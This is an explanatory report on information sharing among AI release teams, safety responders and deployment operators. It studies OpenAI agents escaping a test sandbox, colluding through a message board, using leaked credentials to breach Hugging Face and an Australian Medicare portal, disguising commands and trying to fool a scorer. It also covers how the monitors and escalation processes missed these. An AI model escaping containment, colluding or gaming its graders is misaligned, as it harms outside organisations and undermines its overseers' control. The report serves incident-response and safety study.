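# Information sharing between AI release teams, safety responders and deployment operators

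## The three groups and what each needs to know

AI developers, the companies that train AI models and decide on their release, divide the work of keeping those models safe among several groups. A release team tests a new model, prepares its launch and recommends whether to release it. Safety responders investigate and contain incidents, in which a model or the system around it causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits. Deployment operators run the model in service, either inside the developer or at a customer or partner. Each group learns things in its work that another group needs to make a decision. Some of this information isn't shared, either because someone decided to withhold it or because nobody thought to pass it on.

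### Who does what

In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) assigned a "preparedness" team to measure dangerous capabilities. A Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who decide on a release therefore depend on an account of tests that other people ran.

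The vocabulary of incident response comes largely from cybersecurity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe incident handlers as the people who verify that an incident has occurred, analyse the evidence, limit the damage, find the root cause and restore operations. At an AI developer, the responders include security staff as well as safety and alignment staff, who work on keeping a model's behaviour in line with what its developer intends. The mix matters because an AI incident may not involve an intruder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, but a model breaking out of its limits unprompted could fall under both plans or fit neither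 well. OpenAI acknowledged this in its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion by its models into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Deployment operators are the most varied group. Inside OpenAI, platform safety teams monitor how people use the models and how the models behave in production, take enforcement action and report what they learn to the safety teams upstream. They therefore do some of the work of both operators and responders. A hospital that builds an appointment assistant on a developer's model is also a deployment operator. The hospital knows which records and systems the assistant can reach, while the developer knows the model and may also see traffic from many customers at once. Nelson and colleagues note that a cloud or security provider may similarly spot malicious activity sooner than its clients because it can compare events across customers.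 They recommend that the contract define who passes what information to whom, and who has authority to act.

The three groups are roles, and in a small company one person may hold two of them. The engineer who tested a model on Monday may be on call for it on Friday. She already knows the test results, but she has no colleague to question her reading of them. Large organisations may instead have several response teams, each covering its own part of the network. Nelson and colleagues recommend a single coordinated body in these organisations so that the teams share information.

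### Agents, sandboxes and capability tests

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a software installer. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from the developer's own systems and, in many tests, from the open internet.

A capability test gives a model tasks to find out what it can do. Testers often run it with reduced safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have completed the task. For example, OpenAI estimates the upper limit of a model's hacking ability with its production classifiers switched off. These are filters intended to stop a model from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. The result describes the underlying model, and the product that customers use may behave quite differently. The result may also understate what the model can do.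 OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound because better tools and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities may reveal more.

### The information at stake

Five kinds of information matter most to the exchange between the groups.

| Information | Who produces it | What another group decides with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test results | Release team | Safety responders decide how seriously to take an alert about the model; deployment operators decide which tools and permissions to give it |
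| Known weaknesses, such as a way round a safeguard | Release team; safety responders after an incident | Deployment operators decide where a person must approve the model's actions |
| Test configuration: the safeguards, tools and network access in a given test | Release team | Safety responders decide whether odd behaviour in a test is expected or a breach |
| Earlier incidents | Safety responders, often starting from an operator's report | Release team decides whether to test again or postpone a launch; deployment operators decide whether to search their own logs |
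| Changes to a running model | Deployment operators and the developer's engineers | Release team decides whether old test results still hold; safety responders decide whether to look for the cause of a fault in the change |

Release teams may share capability test results as a single label. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for cyber risk. A model in Tier 1 gives about as much help as public resources, or assists with known methods of attack. A model in Tier 3 can, with tools and no human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A responder who sees unexplained scanning of a network has reason to react faster if the model behind it is in Tier 3. However, OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.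 Two models may therefore have the same label, one after demonstrated attacks and the other as a precaution, and a responder needs the release team's reasoning to know which is which.

The meaning of an alert depends on how the test was configured. In the research environment that OpenAI used before July 2026, network rules varied by workload. Some workloads were supposed to run without internet access, while others needed a browser or software packages. The same outbound request could be routine in one test and a breach in another, and a responder who saw only the request could not tell which it was.

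Known weaknesses are the hardest of the five to share safely, since an account of how to defeat a safeguard is equally useful to an attacker. Incident records pose the same problem because, as Nelson and colleagues note, they can contain data on exploited vulnerabilities. They recommend restricting access to authorised personnel, but also giving responders access to the findings of log analysis at all times. They add that organisations should often share lessons as soon as they identify them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months. This advice supports limiting who can read the material, but gives little support for delaying those readers' access.

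A change to a running model can make earlier test results obsolete. OpenAI may run a lighter evaluation when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. For models under the European Union's AI Act, it also commits to updating its formal report on a model if the grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because further training has changed the model's capabilities or a new integration has made it more dangerous. Both steps depend on the people who change a model telling the people who test it. An outside operator who connects a model to a new database may not know that the release team never tested it with one.

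### Need-to-know and compartmentalisation

Need-to-know is the rule that people get information only if their duties require it, whatever their rank or security clearance. Compartmentalisation applies the rule to a whole organisation by dividing information so that each person sees only one part. Both practices developed in military and intelligence work, where they limit what any one spy, prisoner or careless talker can give away. Thousands of people helped plan the 1944 Normandy landings, for instance, but only a few knew the full plan. The rule can do harm when the holder of information misjudges who needs it. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the staff who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos, the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, worked slowly until he got permission to tell them what the numbers were for, and then invented faster methods themselves. This is one participant's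 anecdote, but it shows how people may need information that nobody would have thought their duties required.

AI developers have an additional reason to divide information and access, because the insider they worry about may be a model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary risk policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends internal compartmentalisation across the industry as one likely safeguard against sabotage by AI systems. At higher levels of capability, it recommends the same safeguard against misuse by employees, including the chief executive. At that higher level, Anthropic's own plans include collecting logs of all critical AI development work in one place and using AI to search them for security threats and other worrying behaviour. A company can restrict what each engineer or model can access and still let its monitors see more, provided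 that the monitors can reach the responders.

### Four ways information fails to help

Information that one group holds can fail to help another group in four ways. The holder may withhold it, deciding not to pass on something they could share. It may never reach the people who need it, even though nobody decided to keep it from them (non-transmission). It may arrive without the context people need to see why it matters. Or it may arrive with that context, and nobody acts on it.

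In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing an agent that processes invoices. When a tester blocks its access to a file in the sandbox, the agent searches old logs, finds an employee's password and uses it to open the file. Three weeks after launch, a customer reports that the agent has logged in to a payroll database through an account nobody gave it. The safety responder on call must decide whether to suspend the agent or treat the login as a setup error.

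Suppose first that the head of the release team deliberately decided not to send the test finding to the responders, for fear that the trick would leak before launch. The responder, who has never heard of the trick, blames a set-up error and leaves the agent running. This is withholding, and whether it was reasonable depends on what the secrecy protected and what harm the delay caused.

The responder can make the same mistake without that decision. In this case, the tester wrote the finding into the launch file and assumed that the responders would read it, but they have no access to the file. The responder can't tell the two situations apart from her position. Identifying this one as non-transmission requires the release team's account.

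In another version, the finding does reach her, as a line in a weekly summary that reads "password reuse in test, one instance". Because the line omits the blocked file and the search through the logs, she takes it for a quirk of the test environment and again leaves the agent alone.

Finally, suppose that she receives the tester's full account and concludes that the agent is probably hunting for passwords. Suspending it would halt the customer's payments and requires a manager's approval. It is Saturday night, and she files a ticket for Monday. Here the information arrived and nobody acted on it. The missing step was escalation, the passing of a warning to someone with authority to act on it. (Nelson and colleagues call the involvement of higher management "elevation" and generally use "escalation" for an increase in resources or a change in time frames.)

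These failures need different fixes. A more generous sharing policy would have helped in the version with the cautious team head, but not with the Saturday ticket, which required a responder who could suspend an agent without anyone else's approval. The failures can also overlap. If the team head had sent a summary but deliberately left out the search through the logs, the responder would have lacked context because the team head chose to withhold it.

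Accounts of real incidents often don't make clear which type of failure occurred. A statement that responders "were not aware" of a finding could describe either withholding or non-transmission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" before the Hugging Face intrusion. Missing a sign is a different failure from seeing it and doing nothing. To tell these failures apart, an investigator has to find out who had the information, whether anyone decided to withhold it, exactly what the recipient received, and what the recipient had the power to do.

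### Response quality

Whether missing information made a difference depends on how the response went. Response quality has four measurable parts: how soon someone detects the incident, how accurately responders judge it, how fully they contain it, and how promptly they tell those affected. Nelson and colleagues make recommendations that correspond to all four.

Detection is the time from the first harmful or forbidden act until a person or monitoring system notices it. A company that counts from its first alert will report a shorter time than one that goes back through the logs to the first act. Judgement is how closely the responders' early view of the cause and severity matches what the full investigation later finds. In the invented case, detection was quick because the customer reported the login, but the judgement was wrong in three of the four versions.

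Containment means preventing an incident from spreading. An investigator can measure it by checking whether the agent or attacker kept any access after the responders believed they had cut it off. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for affected systems leads responders to underestimate an incident, which may then continue elsewhere without their knowledge. They also note that responders sometimes leave an attacker active to gather evidence, and that the attacker can use the delay to go further. Notification is measured as the time between responders learning that an outside party is affected and telling that party.

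Some developers now set targets for parts of this sequence. Since the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI has aimed to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying model behaviour. It also expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The second rule makes containment depend less on judgement, since a responder who lacks the context to interpret an alert should still pause the activity. These are stated goals, which the company may not always meet.

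Responders can be slow or make mistakes even when they have all the information they need, because they are short of staff or judge wrongly. To blame a poor response on missing information, an investigator has to show that the information existed at the time, that the responders lacked it or its context, and that they would probably have chosen differently with it.

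## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must build a working attack. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model did most of the damage. The agents got out of their sandbox through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages, then used leaked credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later established that they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

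OpenAI staff had seen parts of this behaviour since late May. The company's technical report of 26 August dates each event, often to the minute, so readers can trace who saw each warning sign and how far it was passed on.

### Who knew what, and when

The table shows what people at OpenAI knew on each date. The last column counts days from 11 July, when the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server.

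| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Distance from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response | About 46 days before |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found a message board | They advised that the run need not stop | 14 days before |
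| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of the package server; the leaders in charge did not grasp the message board or what it meant | They took the server offline and then rebuilt it | 6 days before |
| 7 July | Nothing new | Staff resumed the cyber tests | 4 days before |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach | Nothing | The breach itself |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | 5 to 6 days after |
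| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged odd activity around the package server | Responders began stopping the tests | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Responders connected their agents to the break-in | They told Hugging Face | 9 days after |

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload a file it needed but could not reach. Other agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had worked out, partly from information on the board, how to make the server fetch material from the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. OpenAI does not identify the team or say who, if anyone, the team told.

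On the same day, other agents found leaked user credentials for Hugging Face and used them to create a repository and a small web application there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in, but its agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts 55 days before OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were behind the intrusion. An investigation in May might have found this activity and led to an early warning.

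On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network and raised an alert. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. They then advised that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Cyber tests are meant to produce scanning and attempted break-ins, so the responders may have taken the activity for a normal, if messy, test. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before the alert, and they kept it until late on 4 July, when the server failed under the load of their activity.

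The outage brought in responders again. This time they found an unauthorised account and signs that agents could run commands on the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator access and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. The rebuild also unintentionally wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

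On-call responders had found a message board eight days earlier, but neither that finding nor the late-May sighting reached these leaders. Having testers and responders work in the same room might not prevent responders' own findings from failing to reach a company's leaders.

OpenAI shared information about the software flaw much more effectively. It reported the flaw on 6 July, one day after opening the incident, to JFrog, the outside company that makes the server software. Security staff customarily report a product flaw to the product's maker. There was no such obvious recipient for a report that an agent was leaving notes for other agents, and the behaviour may not have looked like a security matter at all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood even the July break-in primarily as a security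 issue. Only later did it see the break-in as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developer did not intend. On 5 July, responders looked for stolen credentials and open flaws, which they found and fixed, but agents that are still looking for a way to cheat will try to find another flaw.

Staff resumed cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents found a way back onto the internet. They had a new message board that afternoon. A little over three days after getting back online, they extracted the first data from a Hugging Face server.

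Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI first contacted the company a day later, about its own data as a customer. OpenAI's responders did not examine files that the agents had stored with another outside service until after the alert of 19 July, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package server. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, said at the Black Hat security conference in August that staff had not realised their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By the technical report's dates, however, they realised this on 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

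The response varied widely across the four measures of quality. Detecting the July escape took eleven and a half days, from the first outside connection to the alert of 19 July. Responders misjudged the severity on 27 June and again on 5 July. Containment failed within two days of the July rebuild. It went better after 20 July, although on 29 July OpenAI found another version from the research model's family still running, six days after staff had reported all such work shut down. Notification was the quickest. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection and told the public the next day, but by then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself.

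The alert of 19 July arrived at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine in its cloud infrastructure. Missing history may have slowed the responders, but OpenAI does not say how they spent the time.

### What earlier sharing would have changed

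OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, and one concedes more than the other. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The post also names weaknesses in how staff responded to early warning signs and escalated them as a contributing cause. Neither account claims that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in, and whether it would have depends on which warning had reached whom.

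Reporting the late-May sighting to the people training the models could have had the widest effect. The research model was in training during May and June, while agents could still use the message board and the unapproved route to the internet. OpenAI later found in its records that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during one of the training runs behind this model. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for such behaviour, which makes a model more likely to repeat it. If the training staff had known about the board in late May, they could have closed it and checked what the training was rewarding. The model that entered ExploitGym in July might then have been less likely to try to break out. This is plausible but hard to prove, since OpenAI says only that the training "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

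Responders would have learnt less from the same sighting on 27 June, because they already knew about a message board and about the agents' use of the server to reach other machines. They would still have learnt that the behaviour was a month old, had also appeared outside this test, and had already led to forbidden internet access, which might have changed their advice. But they had most of the facts and let the run continue, so this looks more like a failure of judgement, or of context, than a simple lack of information.

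The events of 5 July provide the strongest case for sharing information. The leaders who handled the outage believed they were dealing with a compromised server, which made a repair and restart reasonable. Had they known that agents in separate runs were cooperating through the server and had used it to get online, they would have had reason to distrust it even after patching its flaws. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, initially cut off all outbound network access for research workloads of this kind, and removed the package server from the environment. If OpenAI had taken these steps on 5 July, they would very probably have prevented the break-in. None of them required knowing about the flaw that the agents used in their next escape, which nobody at OpenAI or JFrog knew about.

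It is less certain that the leaders would have taken such steps. The on-call staff of 27 June had known about a board and had not even stopped one test run. By 20 July there was also a victim, which made halting research much easier to justify. The evidence shows at most that sharing would have given the leaders a good reason to delay the restart of 7 July, when a delay could last have protected Hugging Face.

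Faster contact between the two companies could have helped only OpenAI. If they had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI might have shut down the tests before agents took over part of its own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's address in its records, so the comparison may not have been possible that early.

### What nobody had detected

Better information sharing could not have helped between 8 and 19 July, because nobody at OpenAI had anything to share. The company already used automated monitors to read models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not run them on the evaluations in this incident. Its later monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been in place.

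Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. The system raised an alert at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A responder who acted on such an alert before the breach could have stopped it without knowing what had happened in May or June.

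The replay probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI tested its monitors on the same case it had learnt from to improve them. An incident in September is a fairer test. A model in training got onto the live internet through a network misconfiguration. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, the New York Times reported that month that a retrospective review at OpenAI had found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected.

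OpenAI already offered its customers some of the missing protection through an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the first one carries them out. A later run on a sample of the July records showed that this mode would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had left such protections out because this was a capability test. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks a model's actions, but a poor one to omit a monitor that only watches, since watching does not lower the test result. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

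### Was anything withheld?

In its technical report, OpenAI describes information not being passed on. It does not allege that the late-May team, the on-call responders or anyone else deliberately withheld it, and it mentions no secrecy rule that prevented them from sharing it.

This classification rests on an incomplete account, which doesn't show whether the late-May team filed a report that nobody read, raised the matter with a manager who dismissed it, or thought it too minor to mention. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, objected in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company included essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The advice of 27 June is also unexplained without that reasoning.

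Another set of warnings did reach OpenAI's top executives. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that two employees had written to them months before the break-in. According to the syndicated version, DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company introduced no additional security protocols.

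The Times' reporters saw the employees' emails, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter. Two employees also said that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that the company had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. The article dates the emails only to "months before" and does not connect them specifically to ExploitGym. It discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

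Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety and took any report or concern seriously. He pointed to its internal channels for raising safety issues. He said OpenAI kept improving its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some development. In the reply as DT Next printed it, he did not directly address the emails or the executives' answer.

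If the Times' account is right, these warnings failed in a different way from the late-May sighting. The employees had identified the right problem, since OpenAI later conceded that its monitors were not running on the tests in question, and they reported it to executives with the power to fix it. A better reporting channel would not have helped, because the executives had the information and put the release schedule first. The emails could have led to monitoring that would have found the message board, although nobody could have learned of the board from the emails themselves.

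David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI until he left in the autumn, described a similar but broader pattern. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the company fixes safety problems only as they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises the essay. This is one former insider's opinion, and it is not about any particular decision in June or July.

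### The new escalation rules

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. When OpenAI described the protocol in August, much of it was still in preparation. Its parts correspond fairly closely to the points where the warnings stopped.

For the first part, OpenAI will list the model behaviours that staff must escalate and set a response for each level of severity. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs, both of which had occurred by late May. With such a list, the internal team would not have had to decide whether a few notes on a package server were worth escalating. The protocol will cover what employees notice as well as what automated monitors flag, which matters because people were the first to notice the activity in this case.

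OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a misalignment response, including security and safety staff. On 5 July, someone who studied model behaviour might have asked why the agents had sought control of a package server and what they would do once they lost it.

The protocol's next element, decision rights, is meant to settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, arrange for affected parties to be told, and approve a restart. Approval of a restart may matter most. The decision to resume tests on 7 July was OpenAI's last chance to keep the agents away from Hugging Face, and the company does not identify who made that decision or what they had to check first. A named person with a duty to ask what the agents had been doing might have discovered the on-call finding of 27 June.

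The 30-minute rule requires a pause unless responders can show that an alert is false. It applies to the most severe alerts, which page responders at any hour. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests across the company by type of task or agent, and a mechanism to end a test if nobody answers the page. A 30-minute limit on the alert of 19 July would have stopped the tests roughly two hours before agents read the 956 secrets, provided that the page went out promptly and the stop worked.

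The 30-minute limit might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders that day confirmed that agents were scanning the network but judged that the run could continue. The new rule would have required a pause if "false positive" means that the activity did not happen. But if staff use the phrase for real activity that they consider harmless, they could make the same mistake within the 30 minutes. Clear severity triggers would reduce that risk, because they leave less to the judgement of the person on call.

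A rule for pausing an agent also requires a working way to stop it. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Robinson's essay cites a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

OpenAI also said in August that it was still reviewing the process and operating practices that had shaped detection and response before the incident. That review could answer the open questions about the late-May team and the restart. OpenAI does not seem to have published it by late November, though it may have completed it internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes safeguards. The company now conducts its most advanced training without live internet access, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. These measures address the lack of detection more than the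 lack of communication.

### The outside investigation and its terms

OpenAI investigated the incident with outside lawyers and experts retained to assist them, including the security company CrowdStrike. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the break-in, it promised that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. It also brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. METR measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research works on keeping control of AI systems that may act against their developers.

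Their joint findings appeared as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, together with about 1,300 agent transcripts. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

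Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the test, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible as set and were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

Responders depend on records of what an agent did, but METR and Redwood found that agents had disguised a command as a different one in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a separate record, but an outside reader cannot check whether they do.

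METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover the conduct of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. Those dates excluded the late-May sighting and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. They included the alert of 27 June and the outage of 5 July, but OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were out of scope. METR and Redwood did not see the company's technical report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent check of which OpenAI staff knew what.

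OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR could state at the top whether important material was missing, and it reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The redactions it describes are fairly narrow. For example, OpenAI limited the published text to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also gave other comments on the draft, and the investigators revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

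METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. The investigators say these concerns affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent, with some reason, since OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of data when they reported that theirs was incomplete.

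Others were much more critical. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" and noted that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity since late May. In November, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, objected to framing the incident as the work of rogue agents. They argued that investigating the models' behaviour, rather than management's decisions and the environment the company designed, may produce the company's defence for it.

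The terms METR published support part of this criticism. The investigators could explain in detail why an agent joined the attack, but they had no mandate to ask why a responder let a test continue. Developers still need research on the agents, since they can't write useful escalation triggers without knowing which behaviours come before an escape. The human decisions need a separate inquiry by someone who can obtain internal messages and question the people involved. Nguyen and colleagues list several official inquiries, by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August, as Axios reported, and other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents may show whether the late-May team told anyone what it had seen.

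## The Medicare portal and wiki incidents of 2026

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' part in the July break-in on the day its responders recognised the connection. In two other incidents of 2026, people at OpenAI knew what its agents had done for weeks before the company disclosed it. In one, an agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. In the other, agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff temporarily withheld information in the Medicare case, because they knew whom it concerned and chose to wait.

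### The access in June and its discovery in August

Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, operates the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which closely follows OpenAI's own statement, reports that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics.

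The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts this at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in the United States. The agent found that it could send the server instructions through the public reporting page, and the server would carry them out without requiring an account or password. It read internal files and settings, retrieved statistics and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

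OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because, after the Hugging Face incident, it began searching records of earlier training and evaluation for other organisations that its agents might have affected. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by early October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

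The same search found activity at three other Australian bodies, not all of it clearly an intrusion. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and configuration data, and OpenAI could not tell how much of this the department had meant to make accessible. Agents also downloaded material from the Institute of Health and Welfare that seems to have been public already. A reviewer would have had some reason to check such cases before alarming a government. The Medicare portal was a much clearer case, because no agency intends to let outsiders run commands on its public website.

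### The decision to wait

OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and 29 days after its security team had documented it. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on AI that staff had waited because they wanted "to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published a week before the hearing, conceded that the company "should have handled our response better".

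Committee members also asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers. Kwon replied that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. In his two answers, Kwon explained when OpenAI sent the notice and where it went, but did not identify who made the decision.

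The security team knew, since it documented the intrusion and wrote the email. It is less clear who above that team knew by early September. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned the intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may have known and withheld the information, or his staff may not have passed it on to him.

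The four-week wait did not produce a full account. In the five-paragraph email, the security team described the flaw and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, roughly what a first notice in August would have contained. Waiting for more facts can still be reasonable. A mistaken report wastes the recipient's time, and OpenAI eventually had more than 100 organisations worldwide to inform about incidents of this type.

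The email may also have been wrong about credentials. OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed any. Less than three weeks later, in the statement that IT-Online reproduces, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have found more evidence in the meantime, or it may have used the word differently in the two texts. An agency that believes nobody took its credentials has less reason to replace them, so an early notice with a prompt correction would have served Services Australia at least as well as a late notice. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learnt "it is better to inform even with partial information".

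### What the delay cost the portal's operator

Services Australia did not know about the flaw until its security staff read OpenAI's email. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. The staff opened it on a Friday afternoon, and by Monday they were testing the flaw and working on repairs. A notice in mid-August would probably have led to the same work about four weeks earlier.

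During those weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports home affairs minister Tony Burke's claim that the time between someone detecting a vulnerability and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. This is a politician's rough figure, but even if it is far too low, a month is a long time to leave a known flaw unfixed. The agency also lost the chance to examine its logs soon after the event and to warn other agencies that might have had the same flaw.

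The known harm was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. The main effect of the delay was that Services Australia ran a risk without knowing it.

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, but nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. Agency staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email was sent. Services Australia first replied on 22 September, asking for details that OpenAI had offered in its original message. That reply came 41 days after OpenAI's internal record, with 29 of those days passing before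 OpenAI sent the email and 12 after.

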